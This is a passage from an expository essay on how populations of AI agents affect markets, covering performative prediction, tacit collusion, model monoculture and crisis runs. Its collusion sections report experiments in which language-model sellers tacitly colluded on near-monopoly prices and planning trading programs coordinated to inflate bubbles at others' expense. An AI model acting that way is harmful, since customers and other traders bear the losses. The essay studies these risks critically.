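- **γ (gamma)** is the minimum curvature of the loss, which is the penalty for errors. A loss that rises steeply on either side of the best model stops the model from moving far when the data shift.
- **β (beta)** limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

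Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the feedback gain. When the model forecasts a single number and the penalty is the squared error, γ equals β, so the condition is ε < 1. Sonnemans and Tuinstra's weak-feedback market, with a gain of 0.67, meets this condition.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three assumptions fails, though retraining may still settle. In a simple case from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one-half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app could behave like this if its warning of a jam sent every driver to another road.

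A model can be stable without showing what would have happened in its absence. In a numerical version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, an event has a 70% chance of happening if the forecast is 50%, and each 10 points added to the forecast raise the chance by 2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, because the event then happens 75% of the time. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would reveal no error, and it wouldn't reveal that the event was 5 points more likely than it would have been with a 50% forecast.

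When a forecast's influence on the event is taken into account, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83%. The event then happens about 77% of the time, so this forecast is too high, but it scores better than the stable forecast because it makes the event easier to predict. Training a system to minimise this error can therefore reward it for making people more predictable.

### Several forecasters of one outcome

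Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, model several agents forecasting the same outcome, such as hedge funds whose trades move the price they are forecasting. Each fund's influence depends on its capital. The agents adjust their models a little in each round, and if they adjust slowly enough, they settle on a stable point, which in this model also has the lowest total error. But at any given speed of adjustment, the system can become chaotic if the agents' combined influence is large enough. Tiny differences in its starting point then grow until its path is unpredictable.

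A simpler case shows why the total matters. Suppose each agent's forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction by a tenth of the forecast, and in every round each agent moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. If all the agents start from the same forecast, their forecasts will settle down when there are fewer than 190 agents but swing more and more widely when there are more, even though testing any one agent on its own would reveal no problem.

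Slower adjustment would reduce these swings, because the agents are overshooting. It would not help if higher forecasts raised the outcome. With more than ten such agents, the combined gain would exceed 1, and forecasts would grow however slowly the agents adjusted. Adding agents is dangerous only if it increases their combined influence. A hundred funds that split the capital of one large fund have no more combined influence than that fund had.

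Other results are more reassuring. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) proves that several learners have exactly one stable equilibrium under conditions similar to those for a single learner. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if every learner does nearly as well over time as the best single model it could have used throughout, a random draw from the combinations of models the learners have used is approximately stable. This guarantee covers their whole history, so the models could still keep changing from day to day.

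### AI systems that undermine their own success

Trivedi and colleagues extend these ideas to very capable AI. They call an approach to building AI *solipsistic* if developers train and test a system as though the world will not respond to it. Historical data and fixed benchmarks, for example, don't change when a system learns to exploit them, but people, companies and other AI systems do.

They define the *train-test-deploy gap* as a system's performance on historical data minus its performance once others have responded to it. In their opening scenario, set in 2027, AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' systems overbook in response, and pricing programs react to the apparent demand. Hundreds of people cannot get a meal while tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants, even though every system is doing what its designers asked.

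A system has the *self-undermining property* when the changes that most improve its performance on historical data reduce its performance after deployment. Suppose a change would raise the system's performance by 3 if everyone else carried on as before, but their responses would lower it by 5. Training on historical data would favour the change, and the system would end up 2 worse off. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens if the others respond in their own interest, their responses vary smoothly and hurt the system, and they respond strongly enough. The result follows largely from these conditions, so the proof leaves open how often self-undermining happens. Some responses help the system. For example, people who learn to speak clearly to a dictation program make it more accurate.

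The definition also concerns the system's own performance, which can fall while the outcome gets closer to the fundamental. This happens when programs compete to trade against a predictable mistake, and people who argue that prices are informed rely on it. To show that self-undermining is harmful, Trivedi and colleagues must also argue that a society usually has several possible equilibria and that a powerful system may tip it into a worse one. That is plausible, but their formal argument shows only that it can happen.

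### Whether better prediction would solve the problem

Trivedi and colleagues reject the idea that a sufficiently capable system could solve this problem by predicting how others will respond and allowing for it. They argue that no historical data come from a world that contains the new system, that people who know about a prediction will respond to the prediction itself, and that there are too many actors to model. A system would also have to model other agents' models of its own model, and so on without end. If it stops at some level, it is again treating part of the world as fixed. They also argue that people in open societies are entitled to challenge decisions that affect them, even if the system's predictions are perfect.

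A prediction can still be right when people respond to it. The 75% forecast is exactly right because it already includes its own effect. When predictions affect outcomes weakly enough, retraining the forecaster leads to such a forecast, even if the forecaster doesn't model anyone.

The higher levels in an endless chain of beliefs matter little when the feedback gain is low, but a lot when it is close to 1. In Morris and Shin's model, where the gain is r, each level of belief has r times the weight of the level before it. An agent who ignores everything after the tenth level leaves out 0.1% of the total weight when r is 0.5, but 35% when r is 0.9.

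The argument about missing data is stronger. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same response. This stops being true when the other agents are learning too. A developer could release a system to a few users and measure how they respond, but those users may respond differently once everyone has it.

The evidence from finance is less convincing. Trivedi and colleagues point out that decades of modelling have not produced reliable long-term market forecasts, but prices would be just as hard to forecast if they already reflected everything anyone knew about the companies. They also cite a 2025 study in which language models did badly in repeated games that required cooperation or coordination, and 2020 work in which learning agents found unexpected exploits. Both are too old to settle what current systems can predict.

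Even without these limits, better prediction might not help. In the two-round example, the price overshoots because the speculators correctly predict how others will respond to their purchases. When a few of them buy six shares, they expect to sell at 113, and they do, so they have no train-test-deploy gap.

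## The view that agents which learn each other settle into tacit collusion

When the same few agents meet repeatedly, they may learn that competing hard lowers their profits. Each finds that the others answer a price cut with cuts of their own, so all of them can end up keeping prices high. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, where agents earn more than they would under competition, without any agreement or communication. On this view, agents that predict each other settle into a stable arrangement at the expense of customers or other traders.

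### Why a price cut may not pay

The best-known demonstration comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who let learning programs play a simulated pricing game. In its simplest version, two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. Both set a price, customers buy one of the products or neither, and the game repeats. The game's demand formula gives these profits per round for every hundred potential customers:

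| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| First cuts to 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, where neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. The second is the outcome a monopolist owning both products would choose. From the second outcome, a seller gains 7 by cutting its price for one round. But if both sellers then return to 1.47 in response, for even one round, it loses 12. A seller that expects this response should keep its price unchanged.

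Calvano and colleagues' programs knew none of this at the start. They used *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running score for each action in each situation. Here a situation is the pair of prices from the last round, and an action is a price for this round. The score estimates all the profit, now and later, that will follow from the action. After each round, the program updates the score of the action it just took:

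new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + ρ × best score in the new situation).

The forgetting rate α sets how much the latest experience counts, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose the old score is 100, the round brings a profit of 8, and the best score in the new situation is 110. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, the new score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.95 × 110), or 101.25. The program usually picks the action with the highest score, but it sometimes explores by picking at random, and it does this less often over time.

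Nothing in this formula represents the other seller. A Q-learning program forecasts its rival's behavior only indirectly. If price cuts tend to lead to situations in which both sellers earn little, the low scores of those situations reduce the score for cutting prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the monopoly level. The programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9, or about 30 to 33 in the table's units. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both kept their prices down for a few rounds before gradually returning to the old level. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers. Collusive prices can also move in cycles, as in a related experiment by Timo Klein. The 2023 paper *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous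 exploration* reports that the sellers in that experiment took turns winning the customers.

### Petrol stations and language models

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. In the 2020 version of the study, adopting stations raised their margins by about 9%, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where only two stations competed, margins did not change if one of them adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

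Stations with no competitors did not gain from the software, though they should have if it had merely helped stations judge demand. This suggests that the software weakened competition. It is less clear that the programs learned to collude. Nobody outside the firms saw the code, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites theoretical work in which simple pricing rules raise prices without coordination. But margins rose gradually, which *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) takes as a sign of learning.

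*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language models in almost the same game that Calvano and colleagues used. Each seller was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4, told to maximise long-run profit. Each round, it was given up to a hundred rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was a program.

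The researchers ran 42 games of 300 rounds, 21 with each of two sets of instructions. One set stressed profit again, and the other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level under both sets, but they were higher under the first, where profits were close to a monopolist's. Under the second, the average profit was about 28.6, a little over halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92.

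To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers returned to early rounds of finished games and replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller then raised its price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered the price by a similar amount. Concern about price wars therefore explains some of the high prices, though the effect is modest. The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning experiment because it comes from correlations in ordinary play. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a seller's price tended to be 0.10 higher for each extra 1 that its rival had charged in the previous round, compared with 0.02 under the other instructions.

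### Speculators who hold back

Collusion should be harder in a financial market, where traders see the price but not one another's orders. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market based on Kyle's model to test whether learning programs would still collude. The main version keeps Kyle's noise trader but has two informed speculators instead of one. It also adds investors who ignore news about the asset and buy when its price is below the usual level and sell when it is above.

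Suppose the asset is worth 12 more than its usual price, and each share the two speculators buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys four shares, the price rises by 8, and each makes 4 × 4 = 16. If they collude and each buys only three, the price rises by 6 and each makes 3 × 6 = 18. Either could then earn about 20 by buying 4.5 shares instead, which would leave the other with 13.5. The temptation is the same as in the pricing game, but the harm is different, because collusion moves the price only half of the way to the asset's true value instead of two-thirds.

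Dou and colleagues used Q-learning programs as the speculators, with the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price as inputs. In a market with little noise, the programs earned about 10% more than competing speculators would, or about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. They used a *price-trigger strategy*, trading cautiously until the price moved suspiciously far and then aggressively for a while.

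Dou and colleagues found this by adding unexpected noise orders that pushed the price in the same direction as the speculators' own trades. An order worth 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% each set off a burst of aggressive trading of about the same size, which hurt both speculators and had mostly faded two rounds later. When the researchers hid the previous round's price from the programs, the extra profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the programs were using the price to enforce their tacit collusion.

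Dou and colleagues explain how programs with no concept of punishment could learn this:

1. While both programs explore at random, aggressive trading earns more on average, so it gets the higher scores.
2. As exploration fades, both trade aggressively. Prices move a lot, profits are poor, and the programs learn that this is a bad situation to be in.
3. Aggressive trading after a calm round leads back to that bad situation, so its score keeps falling. Eventually it drops below the score for cautious trading, and both programs switch.

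After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the highest score, so the threat remains in place.

This doesn't work when there is a lot of noise, because each speculator can infer too little from the price about what the other did. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a round, the other did not react. Both still earned more than competition would allow, because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a program places a large buy order and the noise trader happens to buy heavily too. The program overpays, gives large orders a very low score and stops placing them, so the score is never corrected. If it gets lucky instead, it keeps placing large orders until the score falls to a realistic level. Because only the scores that are too low go uncorrected, the programs gradually discard aggressive strategies that would have been profitable.

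Dou and colleagues call the low-noise kind of collusion "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise kind "artificial stupidity". Making the programs care less about the future weakens the first kind but hardly affects the second. Lowering the forgetting rate almost to zero removes most of the second kind, because the programs then average over many more experiences. Price triggers need many investors who ignore news. When there are few, informed traders have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid revealing what they know. Prices are then too noisy to show who deviated, so the learning bias is the only remaining source of collusion.

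Both kinds make prices less informative and reduce liquidity, which is how easily people can trade without moving the price. The speculators know the fundamental perfectly, but the price still fails to reflect it because they aren't competing. This is a problem for relying on competition to keep prices accurate. In the low-noise market, prices became more informative as Dou and colleagues raised the number of speculators from two to nine, so the danger is greatest where only a few traders have the relevant information.

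### Building a bubble together

This kind of collusion leaves prices inaccurate but fairly stable. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises later work by the same three economists on a kind of collusion that makes prices unstable. In their simulated market, trading programs have planning modules that let them work out how a trade now will change the market they face later. The market also contains positive-feedback traders and arbitrageurs with a limited ability to bet against mispricing.

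The planning programs learn to buy heavily at the same time, which raises the price. The positive-feedback traders buy as it rises, and the programs then sell in coordination. Slides published by the European Central Bank liken this to a crash. The programs can also drive a price too low and then buy back. De Long and colleagues' speculators also exploited positive-feedback traders, but each acted alone. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar amplification for learning programs that trade on an automated exchange.

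Colluding over a bubble is harder than colluding over a price, partly because of *time inconsistency*, where a plan that suits everyone at the start stops suiting them later. Each speculator has most reason to break the plan when the bubble is largest. Suppose a share worth 100 has reached 120, two speculators hold ten shares each, and every share sold lowers the price by 1. If they sell at the same pace, each gets about 110 a share. If one sells everything first, it gets about 115 a share and the other gets about 105.

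The other obstacle is *weak punishment*. If one speculator doesn't do its share of the buying, no large bubble forms, so the others have little to punish it with because there are no bubble profits to take away.

In the simulations, the programs overcome both obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Presumably each step of the plan depends on the price having followed the expected path. The attempt would end if the price lagged during the buying stage, while a premature drop during the selling stage would set off a rush to sell and put later bubbles at risk. A speculator that broke the plan at one stage would lose its share of the profits from later stages.

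Here the programs' collusive strategies are stable, but they make the price swing. These strategies depend on having someone to exploit, and the programs settle on them when feedback trading is strong.

### Collusion or poor learning?

Many economists doubt that Q-learning programs are colluding when they charge high prices. *Learning to Charge More* cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration. Suppose two sellers are charging 1.92 when exploration fades. Each may have tried 1.66 only while its rival was pricing at random, and may have given it a misleadingly low score. Neither tries 1.66 again, so prices stay high even though neither seller would punish the other for a cut. *Learning to Charge More* also describes work by Banchio and Mantegazza in which programs that rarely explore make correlated errors and keep returning to high prices together.

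*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) isolates this effect by studying programs that cannot remember past prices and so cannot punish anyone. These programs can still keep prices high for a long time, but the paper proves that with enough exploration, the collusion eventually ends with probability one. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports a study in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude at all.

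The critics are right about some of these results, including the high-noise collusion that Dou and colleagues themselves describe as a learning failure. But poor exploration alone does not explain why Calvano and colleagues' programs responded to a forced price cut with cuts of their own, or why hiding the last price eliminated the extra profit in the low-noise market. Customers pay the same high price in either case, but better learning would fix the collusion caused by poor learning and might make the other kind worse.

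A firm might also fix the learning failure out of self-interest. In the high-noise market, a speculator gains by switching to a more accurate program while its rival keeps a crude one. Dou and colleagues reply that the rival would then upgrade too, leaving both worse off, and that programs able to set their own forgetting rates settled on rates that kept their learning crude. This reply is less convincing for real markets, where people choose the software and a trading firm that finds a better program will probably use it.

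Training time is a more practical objection. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed around a million rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out that German petrol prices change about once an hour, and at that rate a million rounds would take 114 years. Dou and colleagues' simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, or about eight months to 1,600 years at one round a second. Exploration also costs money, since a seller that tries random prices loses sales, and *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) criticises experiments that let programs explore for free.

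Firms could avoid both costs by training their programs in a simulation first. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) makes this point, and finds that programs learn to keep prices high in training even when exploring is expensive. But the collusion may not carry over to a real market. The survey reports that it broke down when researchers moved programs out of the setting they had trained in. The survey also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

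The objection about training mostly doesn't apply to language models, because they arrive already trained and reached high prices within 300 rounds. However, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two similar language-model sellers sustained collusion, but a language model facing a Q-learning program did not. The language model tried to hold its price at 1.59 to signal goodwill. The Q-learning program kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually lowered its price to match at 1.51, close to the competitive price of 1.47. Fish and colleagues did find high prices when the two sellers had different instructions, but both sellers ran on the same model.

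Together, the experiments are good evidence that a few similar agents can learn to collude in a simple, steady market. They give much less reason to expect collusion when there are many agents, when the agents are very different, or when conditions change faster than the agents can learn.

### The same skill as cooperation

Anticipating how others will respond also has good uses. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists understanding other agents among the main capabilities that cooperation needs, along with communication, commitment and institutions. An agent that can predict what others will do, and what they believe and want, is better able to find arrangements that benefit everyone involved.

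Two fishing fleets that share a lake could face the same profits as in the pricing game. If both hold back, the fish stocks recover and each fleet earns 34 a year. If one overfishes, it earns 41 and the other earns 20. If both overfish, each earns 22. A fleet that responds to overfishing by overfishing for a season, then holds back again, behaves much like Calvano and colleagues' programs. Most people would welcome this strategy because the restraint also preserves the lake for everyone else.

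Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents which are good at cooperating may harm those outside the group, and they give collusion as an example. The fleets and the sellers differ in who bears the loss, which an observer cannot tell from the agents' strategies or profits. Making agents worse at anticipating each other would therefore prevent some useful cooperation along with the collusion.

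## The view that the danger is similarity

Agents can also fail together without predicting each other, as the two farms did when they relied on the same faulty weather forecast. This can happen in a *monoculture*, where many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models or data. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field that grows the same crop. On this view, the main danger from a population of AI agents is *correlated failure*, in which many agents make the same mistake at the same time, so their errors do not cancel out.

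### A better algorithm that makes everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens, although people often assume that it improves decisions in normal times. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available.

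In a small example with made-up numbers, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. An evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses an evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
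|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so neither firm needs to predict the other. Both buy it and end up with 61.9 instead of the 62.1 they would have had with evaluators.

The two firms do worse when they share the algorithm because they no longer get a second opinion. The algorithm ranks the best candidate last 12.4% of the time, and then neither firm hires her. Two separate evaluators are each less accurate, but she goes unhired only if both firms pass her over, which happens 11.6% of the time.

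Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when rankings are generated this way, however good the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. The effect disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate. With a factor of 3 instead of 2.2, each firm in the example would average 65.4. Under another standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

The losses also tend to be small. The example loses about 0.2%, and Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan report losses of about 4% in one case and 0.2% in another, though they can construct much worse ones. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that self-interested firms achieve at least half the best possible total value, for any number of firms and sources of advice. The proof requires that no candidate has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank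 any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. They call monoculture "not that bad". That bound still allows large losses, but the typical examples suggest that sharing good advice is a minor problem in ordinary conditions.

### The quant losses of August 2007

Similarity did much more damage in August 2007, when some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds reported losing 5% to 30% so far that month. These funds used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so that a general rise or fall in the market would not affect them. Yet they lost heavily on August 7 and 8, when the US stock market rose.

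Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and bet against the best. The strategy lost 6.85% between August 7 and 9, though its daily returns had typically varied by about 0.5% the year before. On August 10 it gained 5.92%. Real funds magnified such returns by borrowing. With $8 of positions for every dollar of capital, the strategy would have lost more than a quarter of its capital in three days.

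Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its trades lowered the prices of the shares it had owned and raised the prices of those it had bet against. Other funds with the same positions therefore lost money, although nothing had changed at the companies. Many of them cut their positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further. The rebound on August 10 supports this account, because bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect.

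The funds had similar positions partly because they had found the same patterns in the same historical data. Many also used the same commercial software to manage risk. The simulated strategy had shown little sign of stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer funds followed such strategies then, with less money and less borrowing.

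The funds had to react because they were trading with borrowed money. A fund with $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions would have had about $73 million of capital left after the three days. To get back to its original ratio, it would have had to close about $220 million of positions. Khandani and Lo's follow-up (2008), also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling had begun in July. It also found that traders who normally buy when others need to sell had pulled back starting on August 8.

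So similarity largely determined which funds lost money, while borrowing and a shortage of buyers made the losses larger. For this to happen, each fund only had to respond to its own losses, not forecast what the others would do. Better second-order prediction might even have helped, because a fund that understood what the others were doing, and whose lenders let it wait, could have kept its positions and lost less than 2% over the week. Khandani and Lo stress that their evidence is indirect and their account tentative.

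### Errors that don't average out

A crowd of forecasters can be more accurate than any one of its members because their errors partly cancel. How far this works depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose N agents each make an error with variance s, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. To find the variance of the average error, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by N². There are N variances, each equal to s, and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρs. So

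variance of the average error = [Ns + N(N − 1)ρs]/N² = (1 − ρ)s/N + ρs.

As more agents join, the part divided by N shrinks towards zero, but the total can't fall below the other part, ρs, which doesn't depend on the number of agents.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated this floor for language models making trading decisions. A single model had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

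| Number of models | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with the estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

By this measure, an unlimited number of such models is worth only about two independent ones. Copies of a single model are worth even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten copies of one model in a market where they bet on the answers to questions, and found that they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent working alone was right 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error, so the nine extra agents did not measurably improve accuracy.

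### Do more capable models behave more alike?

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between the asset's price and its value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. They then subtracted the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and value could explain, and compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models.

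Pairs of models that scored higher on tests of general ability behaved more alike. Ability and whether the same company had made both models together accounted for roughly half of the variation in how alike pairs behaved, but having the same maker had no detectable effect by itself. If this is right, a bank and a hedge fund that each choose the best available model may end up with similar traders even if they buy from different companies. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of more than three hundred language models, in which errors were most correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even across companies and designs.

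The trading result calls for caution. What remains after subtracting the response to the gap may not be error, because two models that both respond sensibly to a price trend would count as correlated. Weaker models may also be more erratic, and random variation lowers a measured correlation even when the underlying habits are the same. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 separate observations would.

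The floor can fall even when the correlation rises, because the floor is ρ times s. If better models raised ρ from 0.4 to 0.6 but halved s from 0.03 to 0.015, the floor would fall from 0.012 to 0.009. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that ability could affect both quantities, so their evidence that ability raises ρ doesn't by itself show that better models make the whole system riskier.

### True and false information in a simulated market

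Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for one asset, which ran for 100 rounds. The asset's fundamental value began at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two-thirds of the way through. The models received a noisy signal of this value and traded alongside noise traders. Each market used one of three small or mid-sized models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

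The more noise traders the researchers replaced with language models, the closer the price came to the fundamental value. In markets with only language models, the average pricing error was between 1.33 and 2.10, depending on the model. The models that traded most aggressively on the gap between price and value produced the smallest errors. The agents were as alike as they could be, but their similarity helped because they were mostly right.

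In another experiment, every agent received the same eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the language models still kept the price closer to the fundamental than noise traders did. The researchers then replaced it with eight pieces that all falsely claimed the value signal was 25% to 30% too high. Pricing errors rose with the share of language models. When the models made up the whole market, errors were five to seven times those in a market of only noise traders. Only 42% to 68% of the models' orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% under the mixed commentary.

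This shows how badly a shared falsehood can affect similar agents, but the test was severe. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. The researchers tested only one false story and ran each version of the market three times, or five times in the experiment without commentary. Larger models might have been less likely to accept the false story. Mixing different models in the same market might not have helped much, though, because they would all have received the same commentary.

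### When similarity and reaction multiply

The variance floor doesn't depend on agents responding to each other. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model what happens when agents are similar and their trades also change what they forecast. Suppose a shared error makes many AI-driven funds too pessimistic about a company. They sell, and the price falls. The lower price makes it harder for the company to borrow, so its value falls too. The funds retrain their models on the new data and become even more pessimistic.

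Meng and Chen measure the strength of this loop by

r = (adoption × signal correlation × feedback)/price impact.

Adoption is the share of institutions that use AI, and signal correlation is how much of their information they have in common. Feedback is the fraction of any gap between price and value that passes into the value. Price impact is how far an order moves the price. The loop multiplies losses by 1/(1 − r), so r is another feedback gain.

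Because the three quantities in the numerator multiply, moderate increases in each can produce a large increase in r. Meng and Chen estimate adoption at 0.70, correlation at 0.60 and feedback at 0.28. If price impact is 0.5, r is about 0.24 and the loop increases losses by 31%. Raising all three estimates by a fifth brings r to 0.41, and the loop then increases losses by 68%. If feedback is zero, r is zero however similar the agents are. Their shared error still makes prices more volatile, but the loop doesn't amplify it.

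In Nagaraj and Lee's model, there was little for copying to amplify when agents' shocks were independent. Similar agents can make the same error, which does not average out, and their reactions to each other then enlarge it. August 2007 fits this pattern, with forced selling as the reaction.

Meng and Chen estimate that the loop increases extreme losses by 18% to 54%, but this is closer to an illustration than a measurement. They inferred adoption and correlation partly from how similar the holdings and returns of US investment managers had become, and managers can become more alike for reasons unrelated to AI. They also acknowledge that their feedback estimate cannot separate true feedback from investors who are slow to learn. Their argument that the danger accelerates as adoption spreads is weaker still, because it relies on price impact falling, which they describe as a loss of market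 depth. Lower price impact normally means a deeper market, since each order moves the price less.

### Everyone runs at once

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that similarity matters most in a crisis, when an investor's best decision depends on what everyone else does. In their model, each investor chooses whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, a number between 0 and 1. Staying always costs c and pays b only if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing either way.

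When traders have only private information about the system's resilience, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below c/b. If staying costs 4 and pays 10, the threshold is 0.4. AI changes this picture in three ways:

- **Better information** does not move the threshold, but it makes behaviour more extreme. When everyone can see clearly which side of 0.4 the system is on, nearly everyone stays or nearly everyone runs.
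- **Shared information** can create two possible outcomes from the same facts. If traders rely heavily on the same signals, each can be fairly sure what the others have seen. Staying is then sensible if the others stay, and running is sensible if they run.
- **Speed** raises the threshold. If human traders who try to run succeed only half the time while AI traders always succeed, the threshold is 0.2 in an all-human market, 0.3 when half the traders are AI, and 0.4 when all of them are.

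Danielsson and Uthemann expect institutions to develop a "risk monoculture", a common view of risk that leads seemingly different firms to make the same decisions. Firms will copy the most successful designs, buy data from the same few vendors and follow the same regulations. They argue that this will likely make markets calmer from day to day but crises faster and more severe.

This is a theoretical argument, and ordinary market data are a poor test of it. For instance, Chaboud and colleagues found that similar programs caused no detectable excess volatility, but their result is an average over mostly calm days. Unlike the hiring model, the argument also relies on mutual prediction. Shared information is dangerous here because traders use it to work out what the others will do.

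### Whether agreement is a fault

The obvious objection to this view is that agents with accurate information ought to agree. Two good doctors will usually make the same diagnosis, and variety is no reason to want one of them to be wrong. In currency markets, arbitrage opportunities disappeared faster when the trading programs studied by Chaboud and colleagues acted more alike. Ross and colleagues' simulated market was also most accurate when it contained only copies of one model. Making those agents less alike by making them less accurate would have done harm.

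Ross and colleagues reply that the same tendency to act alike becomes a liability when the shared information is false. Agreement can also hide the problem, because ten copies of one model can look from the outside like ten agents that reached the same conclusion independently. Independent agreement would be strong evidence for the conclusion, but agreement among the copies is little more evidence than a single copy's answer.

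Both sides are right, so much depends on how often shared information is badly wrong. Suppose AI traders cut the average pricing error from 10 to 2 in a normal week but raise it to 60 in a week when they all believe a false story. They would still reduce the long-run average error if fewer than about one week in seven were bad. But the average may be the wrong measure. The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated recovered most of its losses within a week, but funds that had already sold missed the recovery.

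Some evidence suggests that these effects have reached real markets. *Unanimously Bullish* cites a study in which trading in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after the launch of ChatGPT, as one would expect if investors were relying on the same models. But one-sided trading could also mean that more investors had correctly understood the same news.

The four views disagree on five questions, and the answers may differ from one market to another. The first is how much agents respond to each other, since similarity is the main danger if they barely do. The second is whether their responses settle, and if so, whether they settle on an accurate price, a distorted one or tacit collusion. The third is whether outside facts, such as dividends or new research, keep influencing the agents strongly enough to correct them. The fourth is whether language models follow the crowd or their own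 evidence when the two conflict. The fifth is whether anyone can detect a failure and intervene before it spreads.

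## High-frequency trading: how much of it responds to other traders?

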